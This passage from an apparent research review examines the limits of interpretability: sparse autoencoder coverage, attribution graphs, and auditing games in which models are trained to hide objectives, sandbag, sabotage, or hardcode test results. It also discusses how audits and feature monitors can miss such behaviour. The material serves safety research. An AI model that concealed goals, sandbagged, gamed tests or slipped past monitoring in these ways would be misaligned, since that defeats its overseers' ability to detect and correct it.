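The team called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features. Some of the dead features may have been rare rather than useless, since a feature that is active on one token in 100 million has about a 90% chance of being missed by such a sample.

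The researchers also checked whether the dictionaries had features for concepts that the model could answer questions about. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active features on the last token, and had Claude write a description of each. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary.

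Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how common it was. The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live features. For the largest dictionary, this threshold was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to be likely to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

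A reconstruction can contain a concept that has no feature of its own. If one feature stands for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, together they identify New York City. The test therefore shows that the list of features is incomplete, but it does not measure how much information the dictionary misses.

The test required existing lists of boroughs and elements to compare with the dictionaries, and nobody has such a list of dangerous mechanisms. Common features are also the easiest to find, so the first few million provide little evidence about what the rare ones will be.

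### The structure of the residual

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) presents evidence from Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 that the error does not consist only of features the dictionary has not yet learned. A larger dictionary therefore might not remove all of it. "Dark matter" is the paper's term for the variance that autoencoders leave unexplained.

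Engels and his colleagues tried to predict each autoencoder's error from the original activations with a linear formula, which multiplies the activations by fixed coefficients and adds the results. Such a formula can pick out features the autoencoder missed if they point in nearly independent directions. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the autoencoder. They call the rest the nonlinear error.

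In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part of the error, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell slightly. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries of the same kind will never explain everything. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

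The nonlinear error matters to the model's predictions. When the researchers ran the model on an autoencoder's reconstruction, its predictions got worse, and adding back either part of the error improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear part was also somewhat harder to interpret, since a new autoencoder trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. This difference is small, so the flat trend is better evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

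Engels and colleagues also found that large and small dictionaries make their largest errors on the same tokens. An auditor who runs a second, larger autoencoder as a check should therefore expect it to miss much of what the first one missed.

### Why a small average error can hide a rare mechanism

Suppose a mechanism acts on one token in a million, and the autoencoder misses all the activity on those tokens. If that activity is of ordinary size, this adds about one millionth to the average unexplained share. An unexplained share of 35% could therefore include 350,000 such mechanisms, and a share of 1% could include 10,000. A mechanism that never acts in ordinary use adds nothing to the average.

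The same problem appears when researchers separately examine the prompts a model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with several circuits for choosing the right name, including the one Wang's team found by hand. When the model answered correctly, the circuits agreed with it on 97.3% to 99.5% of prompts. When it made a mistake, they gave the same answer on only 11.4% to 41.7%. Restoring some omitted attention heads raised one circuit's agreement on mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The contribution of those heads had been hidden in the overall average because the model rarely makes mistakes on this task.

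To rule out a rare mechanism, researchers would need to bound the error's effect on every input in scope, as compact proofs do for small arithmetic networks.

### Tracing one answer through features and error nodes

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a model, but not how the model computes it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace the computation behind a single answer. The method begins by replacing the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary of features trained to reproduce the outputs of the neuron layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

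A transcoder with 10 million features had an average reconstruction error of 11.5% on a small 18-layer model, and one with 30 million features had an error of 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. When features replaced its neurons, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. This test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

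To study a particular prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply the difference between the features' output and the real output at each layer. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine where information moves between tokens. The resulting model reproduces the original's output exactly. This match isn't evidence that the features are right, because any account would match exactly if its errors were added back in.

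*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that the two-step mechanism was real. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step mechanism was not the only one behind the answer.

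*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes two scores that measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or the prompt, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output through features alone.

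The replacement score is stricter because it counts an error anywhere along a path. Suppose a prompt activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B determines the output. If A, B and the output each receive 90% of their input from the step before and 10% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.9 and the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

For one example graph, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate dictionary for each layer, the completeness score for the same prompt was 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Most graphs are too large to read, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes. In another example, reducing a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

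### What the graphs don't show

Lindsey's team estimate, based on their own judgement, that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the graphs treat attention patterns as given. Ameisen's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that is active after the letter B. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer, because that step depended on the attention patterns. The completeness and replacement scores don't reflect this omission, because they measure error nodes within the graph, and the computation of attention patterns isn't in the graph.

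In other cases the important step is lost in the error nodes. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, the model refused. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they could not trace how the model had recognised the request. This is a problem for auditors, because people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write unusual prompts.

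The graphs also show only active features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to find these features among tens of millions of others and work out why they were inactive.

Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could compute the activations differently from the model. To test for this, Ameisen's team made matching changes to the original model and to its replacement. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a score of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Over more layers, the effects diverged considerably. The graphs are therefore better evidence about single steps than about long chains of them.

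### Coverage reported in 2026

Some later scores are higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents open software for training cross-layer transcoders and gives results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. The transcoders explained 70% to 80% of the variance, and the graphs had completeness scores of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8.

These numbers are hard to compare with earlier ones because the scores depend on the prompts as well as the method. In tests on 300 conversations, *Turn-Averaged SAEs* found that both scores rose as the conversations got longer. This may be because the computation spreads over more features in longer texts, which would raise the scores without anyone understanding the model better.

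*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a model's weights instead of its activity. The lead authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The team studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and split the 24 weight matrices in its attention and neuron layers into subcomponents, each of which responds to one pattern of activity and produces another. The subcomponents and a remainder always add up to the original weights.

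This provides component completeness for those matrices, since every weight belongs to some part, and unlike attribution graphs it includes the computation of attention patterns. But a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. For example, the matrix that leaves any pair of numbers unchanged is the sum of a part that keeps the first number and a part that keeps the second, which splits (7, 3) into (7, 0) + (0, 3). It is also the sum of a part that replaces both numbers with their average and a part that keeps the differences from the average, which splits (7, 3) into (5, 5) + (2, −2). Both splits are exact, and the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either.

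Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also require that, on any given input, only a few subcomponents matter and the others can be weakened or removed in any combination without changing the output. If two parts cancel, like v₂ and v₃ in the toy network from the previous section, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so this condition counts both as important. Since nobody can test every combination, the team trained the subcomponents against random combinations and against combinations that an optimiser had chosen to change the output as much as possible.

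About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, of which an average of 205 matter for each token. The team then measured how well the model predicts text when parts of it are missing:

| What they kept | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The same, with unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
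| Only subcomponents with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it predicted equally well. A model improves quickly at first and slowly later, so a small increase in loss can mean a large drop in this figure. For comparison, the team cite an earlier sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10% when it replaced GPT-4's activity at a single layer. They caution that this comparison assumes the two models were trained with similar efficiency.

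The 82.4% figure shows that the subcomponents contain nearly all of the model, but it doesn't measure whether anyone understands what they do. The lower rows are more relevant to explaining the model's mechanisms, because they test whether the method can identify which parts are necessary on a given input. On that test, the decomposition keeps most of the reduction in loss from training, since guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. But it loses the later improvements, which took most of the training compute.

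Harder tests also exposed larger failures, as they did for the GPT-2 circuit. The researchers used an optimiser to search for damaging combinations and measured how far the model's predictions moved, where 0 means no change. The predictions moved by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40 after 320. The researchers describe their decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more, though they don't think a good decomposition should withstand every such attack.

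They also noticed that some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activity they read was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. An auditor who labelled such a subcomponent only from its positive examples would make the same mistake as the auditor who tested the absolute-value network only on gains.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decompose activity and weights together, tying each part of the weights to the features it reads or writes. They demonstrate the method on Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times as large as Goodfire's, and use it to recover mechanisms behind the indirect object circuit. Linking weights to features makes the choice between decompositions somewhat less arbitrary, but the result then depends on whether the features are the right ones.

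### Is there a definite list of features?

The plan to enumerate features assumes that a complete list exists. The strong form of this assumption is that a model represents everything it uses in its computation as directions in its activity, and that people can understand what each direction means. As Engels and colleagues note, Lewis Smith argued in 2024 that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that some features are directions.

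One objection is that a dictionary can grow without coming closer to how the model works. Suppose a model represents dates with 12 features for months and 31 for days. A large enough dictionary might instead learn a separate feature for each of the 366 dates. It would reconstruct the activity perfectly, but with hundreds of entries that the model doesn't use as units. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every example in its data.

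A more serious objection for safety is that a model may do something without representing it. A chess program may choose a move because it has searched thousands of continuations, and no single part of the program has to contain the reason. Similarly, a model might deceive people through the combined effect of many ordinary computations, with no feature for deception. Someone who checked a complete list of its features for signs of danger would then miss the deception.

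Experiments with dictionaries of different sizes support part of this criticism. Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2024 that larger dictionaries add both features that smaller ones lack entirely and finer versions of features that smaller ones already have. In 2025 Leask and colleagues argued that the features are therefore not canonical, meaning they are not the one correct set of basic parts. Barez and colleagues also point out that training the same autoencoder from a different random starting point can produce different features.

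Ameisen's team saw something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoders grew. A general feature can also be inactive on some of the cases its label covers. For example, a dictionary may contain a feature for American cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles, because those two have features of their own. An auditor who relied on the general label would not expect the exceptions.

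The researchers reply that concepts exist at several levels of generality, and that current dictionaries force them all onto one level. Newer designs are meant to learn general and specific features together. If these succeed, the instability will have been a fault of the method, and the network may have a definite structure, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which words in new examples activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The descriptions did little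 better than guessing on a control that replaced every word with fresh noise.

A high score on this test may only reflect the structure of the text, which even a random network partly preserves, so it doesn't show that a feature captures something the model learned.

There is good evidence against the stronger conclusion that the features are meaningless. Heap's team found that features from random models mostly respond to one or a few particular tokens, whereas features from trained models become less tied to single tokens in later layers. Bricken's team had found that the scores did separate trained from random models with one layer, and Heap's team saw a clearer difference in small models than in large ones. An earlier study of networks trained on chess also found much more meaningful structure in them than in random networks. The problem is therefore at least partly that the scores miss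 a real difference between trained and random models. But anyone who cites the scores as evidence of coverage should also report them for a random model.

### Whether full reverse engineering is worth pursuing

The ambitious position is that researchers should keep working towards a complete account. Lindsey's team describe their goal as reverse engineering how models work, and Ameisen's team want interpretable parts and connections that hold for every input. They acknowledge that an attribution graph falls short of this because it holds for only one prompt. They expect progress to come either from gradual improvements or from a very different way of decomposing models.

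Supporters can point to Goodfire's work as a step in this direction. Bushnaq's team used their understanding of individual weights to edit part of their model by hand, and the edit predictably changed how the model predicts emotions. The results for attention layers are also new, and attention was one of the main gaps in the 2025 graphs.

Neel Nanda once hoped for complete understanding but no longer expects it. In a podcast quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that models are too messy for researchers to understand enough of them to offer robust guarantees. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Part of the argument is that companies may deploy very capable systems long before anyone could finish a complete account.

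As an alternative, Nanda and his team have turned to pragmatic work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring the progress of this work on proxy tasks, which are test problems that stand in for the real ones. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had come to favor probes, simple classifiers that detect a chosen concept in a model's activity. He regards them as one of several methods that can each add some confidence that a system is safe.

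The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls this approach "quietly broken", though it grants that the approach is appealing when time seems short. It describes the ambitious programme as a long-term bet that understanding networks will pay off in ways nobody can specify in advance. If that is right, a team that judges every project by its results on a chosen task may abandon the research that would have mattered most. But the bet is hard to evaluate because its supporters can't say when a lack of results should count against it.

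The two sides disagree more about the future than about the present. Neither claims anyone has accounted for a whole large language model, and there is no evidence in the 2026 figures that anyone is close. The residual has declined slowly, which supports Nanda's view, but methods are changing so quickly that it is risky to assume the decline will stay slow.

Giving up on a full account of a model weakens safety arguments, because a probe can reveal a mechanism that somebody thought to look for but can't show that no others exist. A team that gives up on one would have to rule out a danger without listing everything in the model, or settle for evidence about how often its methods find the mechanisms that are present. It can gather that evidence by training known mechanisms into a model and asking auditors to find them.

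## Audits of models with planted mechanisms

Auditors who search an ordinary language model for hidden mechanisms can't tell how many they have missed, because nobody has a full list. If researchers plant the mechanisms themselves, without telling the auditors what they are, they can count how many the auditors miss. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours, which suggests a miss rate of 30%. With a sample of only ten, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

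These tests usually score auditors on naming the behaviour, not on describing the computation behind it, so they are more relevant to exclusion claims than to claims that an account covers every component.

### The hidden objective

Most later tests follow *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Marks's team gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models.

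The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it on answers that exploited these biases, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen this behavior and teach the model to conceal its objective. They left a few of the biases out of this later training to test whether the model had learned a general objective or only separate habits.

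Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. This is evidence of how easily a team can find one particular objective, but it doesn't measure what share of a model's mechanisms a team would find. Anthropic's AI agents later attempted the same audit and succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were key to the agents' success.

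Both tools benefited from the way Marks's team had planted the objective. The training data included documents that described the biases, so a search could turn up something close to an answer key. The team's sparse autoencoder was also trained on those documents. A flaw that arose by accident might not be described anywhere in the training data.

A copy of the model was harder to audit. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Two unusual ways of sampling text, found by Marks's team, had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples in the original model. Both rates were close to zero in the copy.

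Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned, and applied it to this copy. Over 100 questions, the copy described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the add-on, but it never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. An auditor could have listed 16 real biases and still missed their common cause.

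### Detection rates by tool

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through documents describing it and through conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other.

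An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It finished every attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Letting the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
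| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not look inside the model. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

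The agent sometimes failed to use relevant evidence that its tools provided. One model's planted behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. But on one of the models that opposed AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16.

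How the researchers trained the models affected the success rate about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger kind. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Success rates also depend on how well the tool is built. In their own comparison on the same 56 models, Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their add-on and 53% for the next-best tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new version of honesty steering that found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original version. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also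 reports large gains on those models from a method that analyses how training changed the weights, but it hardly helped on models trained on demonstrations.

Some of this progress may be specific to the benchmark. Developers who know the 14 behaviours can keep adjusting a tool until it finds them, which they can't do for a mechanism nobody knows about. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its agents, which it both developed and tested using the Marks game.

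### Audits that include harmless models

The agent in AuditBench knew that every model had something to find. Real auditors don't know whether a model does, and they can also wrongly suspect a harmless one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a test for both kinds of error at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities during a test. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three harmless ones with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly, because they suspected all three harmless models and missed one sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, while random guessing would average two and a half.

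Anthropic's auditors did much better in a test of its pre-release audit process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and tested them alongside two harmless versions. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged the other two in its summaries of individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into one report.

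The saboteurs had no training in concealment, whereas Taylor's team designed their models to defeat the auditors. The two tests differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains the results, but AuditBench found that better concealment training makes models harder to audit.

### Estimating how many mechanisms two teams missed

An ordinary model has no planted mechanisms to count, but two teams can compare their findings. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

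Suppose two teams examine a model independently. The first finds 20 mechanisms, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team has therefore found two thirds of the second team's mechanisms. If it has also found two thirds of all the mechanisms in the model, the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different mechanisms between them, so about five remain.

This estimate assumes that every mechanism is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that the model contains 60 mechanisms, and that 40 of them are hard for both teams:

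| | In the model | First team finds | Second team finds | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mechanisms | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Hard mechanisms | 40 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 15 | 9.9 |

The teams would report almost the same numbers and again estimate about 30 mechanisms, but 35 would remain unfound instead of five. The estimate is too low because both teams mostly found the easy mechanisms, even though neither influenced the other. If some mechanisms were undetectable to both teams, the lists would contain no information about how many there were.

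In practice, different searches are likely to miss the same things. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes tend to fail on the same tokens, and successive searches for pentagon tilings missed the same types.

The estimate can also be too high. If the teams describe five of the shared mechanisms so differently that nobody notices the descriptions match, the overlap falls to five and the estimate doubles to 60. Without an agreed way to tell when two descriptions refer to the same mechanism, the estimate isn't reliable even as a minimum.

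Planted mechanisms provide another way to estimate how many mechanisms a model has. If researchers plant 10 mechanisms, and auditors find six of them along with 12 others, the auditors' detection rate for planted mechanisms is 60%. At the same rate, the model would have about 12 / 0.6 = 20 mechanisms of its own. But if auditors find those at only half that rate, it would have about 40.

### Three hundred inputs without a surprise

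Auditors can also test an account of a model by running the model on random inputs and looking for behaviour that the account doesn't explain. If they try 300 inputs and find none, they can say with 95% confidence, using the 3/n bound from the first section, that unexplained behaviour occurs on fewer than about 1% of inputs.

These audits can't show that a model has no unexplained behaviour. If a behaviour occurred on one input in a thousand, 300 tests would miss it 74% of the time, and they would almost certainly miss a behaviour that required a password.

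Two of the saboteurs that Treutlein's team trained committed blatant sabotage on less than 1% of coding requests from Claude's ordinary users, so 300 random requests might well have revealed none. The automated auditor generated about 2,100 conversations from some 700 instructions, many of which put the models in situations where they might misbehave. Such a search is better at finding rare behaviour, but it can't measure how often the behaviour occurs in normal use, because the conversations aren't a random sample of that use.

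The same arithmetic applies to the auditors. Even if an auditor found all 14 behaviours in AuditBench, the miss rate for behaviours of that kind could still be as high as 19%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, researchers would have to plant about 300 different behaviours, not just the same 14 in more models, and the auditor would have to find every one.

### Whether planted mechanisms resemble natural ones

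All these miss rates are for planted mechanisms. They apply to a model's own mechanisms only if those are about as hard to find, and there is evidence that they may be harder.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared 33 narrowly finetuned models with the models they came from. They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations on the first few tokens. The average often revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent with access to these differences was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the model.

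The researchers suspect that the trace appears because all the training examples share a subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, although some models then learned the planted material less well. Ordinary training data is varied, so a mechanism that arises from it may leave no such trace.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of training more directly. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models of about a billion parameters each. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but some quirks were still much easier to find than others. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the model's original training data, often made it harder to find. Quirks were usually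 much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. The ranking of the other methods varied by quirk and tool.

However, making a planted model more realistic can also make it easier to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that training a model only to show a planted behaviour can damage its other abilities. One such model repeated itself in ordinary conversation. They re-examined 19 of the models from Szablewski's study with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly the tool revealed its planted behaviour (correlation 0.76).

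These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of realism. Spreading a behaviour through varied training data can hide it, while planting it without damaging the rest of the model can make it easier to read. The findings show that success rates depend heavily on how a behaviour got into the model, but they don't show how different the rate would be for natural mechanisms. If a tool misses many planted behaviours, its failure to find a similar behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. Even finding nearly all of them helps support a safety case only if there is also reason to think that the planted behaviours are at least as hard to find as the dangerous ones.

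Taylor and colleagues think that their sandbagging models may have met that condition. A model that starts sandbagging by accident might write out its reasoning, which auditors could read, but these models had learned to sandbag without doing so. The team considers this a fair test of what a malicious developer could do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a developer could also insert some behaviours that no efficient test can find.

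For accidental flaws, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends creating test models in a way that could plausibly occur in practice, such as reinforcement learning in which the model discovers how to cheat. The model's internal representations are then more likely to match those of a real model with the same flaw. But when a flaw develops by itself, researchers know less exactly what the model has learned, so they have a less reliable answer to compare with the auditors' findings.

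## Safety cases that rest on finding every dangerous mechanism

Audit results affect what a company does with a model only if somebody uses them in an argument about whether the model is safe. In 2024 Anthropic published a sketch of such an argument based on interpretability, which would require researchers to know enough of a model's features that it could not sabotage the company without activating a known one. The arguments that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since made about real models rely much less on interpretability, and neither company claims to have found every mechanism.

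### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the two. Engineers usually start with one broad claim and divide it into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. They also have to argue that the smaller claims together imply the broad one.

Suppose an auditor claims that the absolute-value network from the first section never reports a loss as a gain. Her evidence is a million tests without an error. Her argument is that the tests are typical of the numbers the network will receive. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a safety case, and there are three kinds:

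| Defeater | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The network reports a loss of 2 as a gain of 2 |
| Undermining | The evidence | A fault in the test program recorded errors as correct answers |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | All the tests used gains |

A correct rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. The other two only remove support for the claim, which may still be true. The auditor can respond to a defeater by collecting more evidence or by narrowing her claim, in this case to gains. She can also leave the doubt unresolved if she explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

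Behavioural tests alone can rarely support a strong claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) notes that for systems capable of severe harm, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of about one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, this would take about three billion tests without a failure, all drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system. No known method reaches that level through behavioural tests alone, which is one reason to look for evidence inside a model.

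### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

Roger Grosse of Anthropic outlined three possible arguments in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could do catastrophic harm, for instance by helping with biological weapons or doing AI research on their own. Such a model might also be able to undermine the tests and monitoring meant to show that it is safe. Grosse presented the sketches as hypothetical, not company policy.

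In the interpretability sketch, researchers use sparse autoencoders or similar tools to find features associated with deception and harmful plans. They then monitor these features while the model is in use. The features fall into two grades, with a different rule for each:

| | High concern | Medium concern |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Intent to carry out a harmful plan | Deception |
| Activity in harmless use | Almost none | Some, for example when the model plays a dishonest character |
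| What the company does | Withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one if the feature is active more than a handful of times | Analyses the session in detail |

The rule for high-concern features allows very few false alarms. If a model handles a billion sessions and a "handful" means five, the feature can activate on at most one in 200 million harmless sessions.

Researchers would also manipulate features to see whether the model behaves differently when it classifies its input as a test. They would check the whole method with red-blue games, which are audits of deliberately misaligned models.

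The argument assumes that at least one monitored feature is active whenever the model sabotages the organisation or undermines oversight. If this is true, the model is doing neither when all the monitored features are inactive.

This premise is a completeness claim because it means that the model contains no mechanism for sabotage that leaves every monitored feature inactive. It is less demanding than a full account of the model, since researchers could leave most features unidentified. Monitoring a single feature would be enough if every route to sabotage passed through it, but researchers would still have to show that no route bypasses it.

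For example, suppose an attacker has poisoned the training data so that the model weakens the security of any program that contains a certain phrase. The model might learn to do this automatically, without representing a harmful plan. The feature for harmful intent would then stay inactive, and the company would take that as evidence of safety.

Grosse did not think any of the sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. The other two, however, don't require a list of the features behind every kind of sabotage. In the control sketch, the company assumes the model may be trying to deceive it, limits where the model can be used, and has weaker but more trustworthy models check its outputs. In the incentives sketch, researchers study whether training rewards deception. Both have other difficulties, such as creating test situations that the model can't distinguish from real ones.

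### Features that are never active in ordinary use

The interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find the features of high concern. If a feature is never active in a sparse autoencoder's training data, including it in the dictionary can't reduce the error, so training doesn't push the autoencoder to learn it. Under the sketch's rule, the company has to withdraw the model unless its high-concern features are almost completely inactive in ordinary use. An autoencoder trained on ordinary use is therefore least likely to contain the features that matter most.

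Even a slightly active feature would be hard to find. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for many harmless, uncommon concepts.

Researchers could try to make the features active artificially. Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways to do this, each with a weakness:

| Where researchers could look | Why the result might not apply |
|---|---|
| The model before its safety training | Safety training may have changed the features |
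| Transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not produce itself | Reading about harm may activate different features from planning it |
| The model when someone tells it to misbehave | A safe model should refuse to do anything catastrophic |
| The model while researchers alter its activations | Features learned from the altered model may not fit the normal one |

All these methods assume that a feature found under artificial conditions would also be active if the model committed sabotage on its own. Goldowsky-Dill thought that researchers could collect enough evidence to show that this was likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. To test it, they would need realistic misaligned models. Making models with poisoned training data seemed feasible to him, but making realistic schemers seemed difficult. A company could wait until it caught a real model scheming and study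 that one, but he called this "a risky game to be playing".

He was more optimistic about features of medium concern, because researchers can observe them in harmless settings. A deception feature might activate while a model plays a dishonest car salesman. Researchers could then check whether the same feature activates when the model tells a user that a program with a hidden flaw is secure.

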